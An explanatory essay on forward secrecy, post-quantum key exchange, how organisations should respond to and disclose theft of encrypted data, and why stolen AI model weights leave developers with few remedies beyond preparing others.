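Most modern internet connections have forward secrecy, which means someone who steals a server's long-term key can't use it to read old traffic. In the classic version, a browser picks a random number a and a bank picks a random number b. The browser sends gᵃ and the bank sends gᵇ, where g is a public number and the arithmetic again wraps around at a large prime. The browser raises gᵇ to the power a, the bank raises gᵃ to the power b, and both get the same key, gᵃᵇ. Afterwards they delete a and b. The bank uses its long-term key only to prove that its messages came from it.

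Many websites once used a system in which the browser encrypted a session key with the website's long-term RSA public key. Anyone who stole the matching private key could decrypt all the traffic they had recorded from that site using this system, possibly years of it.

Forward secrecy doesn't help if somebody breaks the key exchange itself. The eavesdropper, who has recorded gᵃ and gᵇ, could use a large quantum computer or a good enough mathematical attack to calculate *a* from gᵃ and then the key, even though years have passed since the browser deleted *a*. The elliptic-curve version that most connections now use has the same weakness.

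Using a new key for each connection may still make the attack more expensive. If each calculation cost $1,000, reading a million recorded connections would cost $1 billion, compared with $1,000 if one old RSA key protected them all. A spy agency would have to choose its targets. This advantage would shrink as the calculation got cheaper, or if the work on one connection helped with the next.

### Post-quantum encryption

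To protect new traffic, the holder has to replace the key exchange. NIST published a post-quantum standard for this, ML-KEM, in 2024. Many systems combine it with an elliptic-curve exchange and derive the session key from both results, so an eavesdropper has to break both. If the elliptic-curve exchange has a 50% chance of being broken while a file is still sensitive, ML-KEM has a 5% chance, and the two are independent, the file has a 2.5% chance of exposure. That chance would be higher if the same AI could find both attacks, but it can't exceed 5%.

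The combination adds only about two kilobytes to the opening messages of a connection. The hard part is finding every system that needs the change, including old devices and links between backup sites. Faisal reports that eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, have jointly urged organisations to switch as soon as possible.

The law firm MoFo advises clients to identify the encrypted data that will stay sensitive longest, and to delete whatever they have kept only because encryption made it seem safe. This is good advice, because new encryption can't protect copies somebody has already taken, so the holder has to treat recorded traffic as stolen.

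### What to do after a theft

Suppose a thief copies a clinic's encrypted backup of 20,000 patients' records. The clinic should first write down exactly what the backup contained and how it was encrypted, including the cipher, how the key was made, and whether the system wrapped that key with RSA or elliptic curves. If somebody publishes an attack in 2033, the clinic can use this record to check whether the attack applies to the stolen backup, since nobody there is likely to remember the details.

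To find out what was stolen, the clinic needs access logs from before the theft. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest planting decoy records that no legitimate user would have a reason to open, so that any access raises an alarm.

Next, the clinic should assume that the thief will be able to read everything, and it should change whatever it can. F5 did this for its customers when it fixed flaws described in its stolen files.

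| Stolen item | Can anyone change it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff passwords and access keys | Yes, within hours | Replace them all |
| Payment card numbers | Yes, within days | Ask the banks to issue new cards |
| US Social Security numbers | Rarely | Help patients freeze their credit, so that a thief can't easily borrow in their names |
| Recordings of phone calls | No | Stop accepting a voice as proof of identity |
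| Genetic results | No | Warn patients that the results also concern their relatives |
| Therapy notes | No | Prepare patients for blackmail and tell them whom to call |

Some data, such as a person's voice or genetic information, can't be changed after a theft, so the aim is to make it less useful to a thief. This often depends on other organisations. A stolen voice recording is much less useful once banks stop accepting a caller's voice as proof of identity. Laws can also help. US law bars health insurers and most employers from using genetic information against people, although it doesn't cover life insurance.

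Past writing is harder to deal with. If a thief has pseudonymous interviews, the people interviewed can edit their public profiles to remove details that would help identify them, such as the dates of an unusual job. Archived copies may survive, so this will protect only some of them.

A thief can wait a long time before using stolen data, and a warning is most useful before then. A hacker copied psychotherapy records from the Finnish company Vastaamo in 2018, and the blackmail of its patients began in 2020. If patients had known in 2018, they could have told their families in their own way, or at least been ready for the blackmail message.

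The clinic should also schedule regular reviews of the theft. Once a year is reasonable, with an extra review whenever researchers publish an attack on its encryption or a model learns to exploit similar data. OPM made a similar promise about the fingerprints stolen from it. Someone has to take over the reviews if the clinic closes or a larger company buys it. They can stop when the records can no longer hurt anyone, which for genetic results may be after the patients have died.

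### When to tell people about stolen encrypted data

According to MoFo, companies in the US and elsewhere generally don't have to disclose the theft of encrypted data unless the thief also got the key. California's law works this way, and federal rules on health data exempt records that a hospital has encrypted to an approved standard.

Under the GDPR, an organisation has to tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It has to tell the people affected if the risk is high, but not if encryption makes the data unintelligible to the thief. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidance, the organisation may have to notify later if somebody obtains the key or a flaw in the encryption comes to light. It has to document every breach, including those it doesn't report.

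There are sensible reasons for these exemptions, which reward companies for encrypting data. Most stolen files will probably never be read, and someone who gets a warning about every stolen encrypted backup may ignore a warning that matters.

But if the company waits to warn people until the stolen data becomes readable, it may not know when that happens, because the thief won't announce it. By then the company may also have shut down or lost touch with its customers. If 10% of its contact details go out of date each year, it could reach only about 35% of the people after ten years (0.9^10).

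An early warning can give victims of a data theft time to make the stolen data less useful. In December 2022, the password manager LastPass announced that a thief had copied its customers' vaults, which held their passwords in encrypted form. The thief could make unlimited guesses at weak master passwords offline. Customers who changed their stored passwords and moved their cryptocurrency to new wallets made the stolen copies nearly worthless. US investigators later linked a cryptocurrency theft of about $150 million in January 2024 to the stolen vaults.

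Strong symmetric encryption should withstand quantum computers if the thief has no copy of the key, even an encrypted one. MoFo's claim that quantum computing is expected to make current encryption easy to crack is therefore too broad. MoFo gives it as a reason for companies to consider voluntarily telling people when encrypted data is stolen.

A better policy would depend on how the data was protected and on what people could do with a warning. If the key was strong and never left a secure device, the company can record the theft and keep reviewing it. If the encryption relied on RSA, elliptic curves or a password that someone could guess, and the data will stay sensitive for years, the company should tell people now. It should tell them that nobody is known to have read the data, and what to change in case somebody does.

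The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 make this more urgent. A business whose RSA-protected files were stolen in 2021 can't yet tell whether the weaknesses affect those files, but it should reopen the case, because it probably assumed the encryption would last when it decided to say nothing.

### Why stolen weights are different

A developer whose weights have been stolen has almost none of these remedies. It can't reset a model as it would a password, or send a fix to a copy that runs on the thief's own computers. It can't warn the victims because nobody knows who they will be. Courts can punish a thief they can reach, but they can't be sure of finding every copy.

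*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) similarly argues that developers lose control of weights they publish, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. Hardware is one possible chokepoint for stolen weights, because a very large model needs many AI chips. Cloud companies might refuse to run a stolen model if they could recognise it. This could hinder a criminal gang, but not a state with its own data centres.

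A developer whose model has been stolen can still prepare others for what the thief will do with it. The developer still has its own copy, so it can remove the safeguards in a secure setting and test what the model can do without them. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use it to search important programs before the thief does and report the flaws to the people who can fix them. If the model could help with biological weapons, governments and the companies that make DNA to order need to know quickly.

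A thief can start using a stolen model on the first day, so a developer should do most of this work before any theft. For each model that a state might want to steal, the developer can decide in advance whom to call, which programs to check first and who has the authority to share the results. This work is useful even if no theft happens, because free models will probably become as capable.
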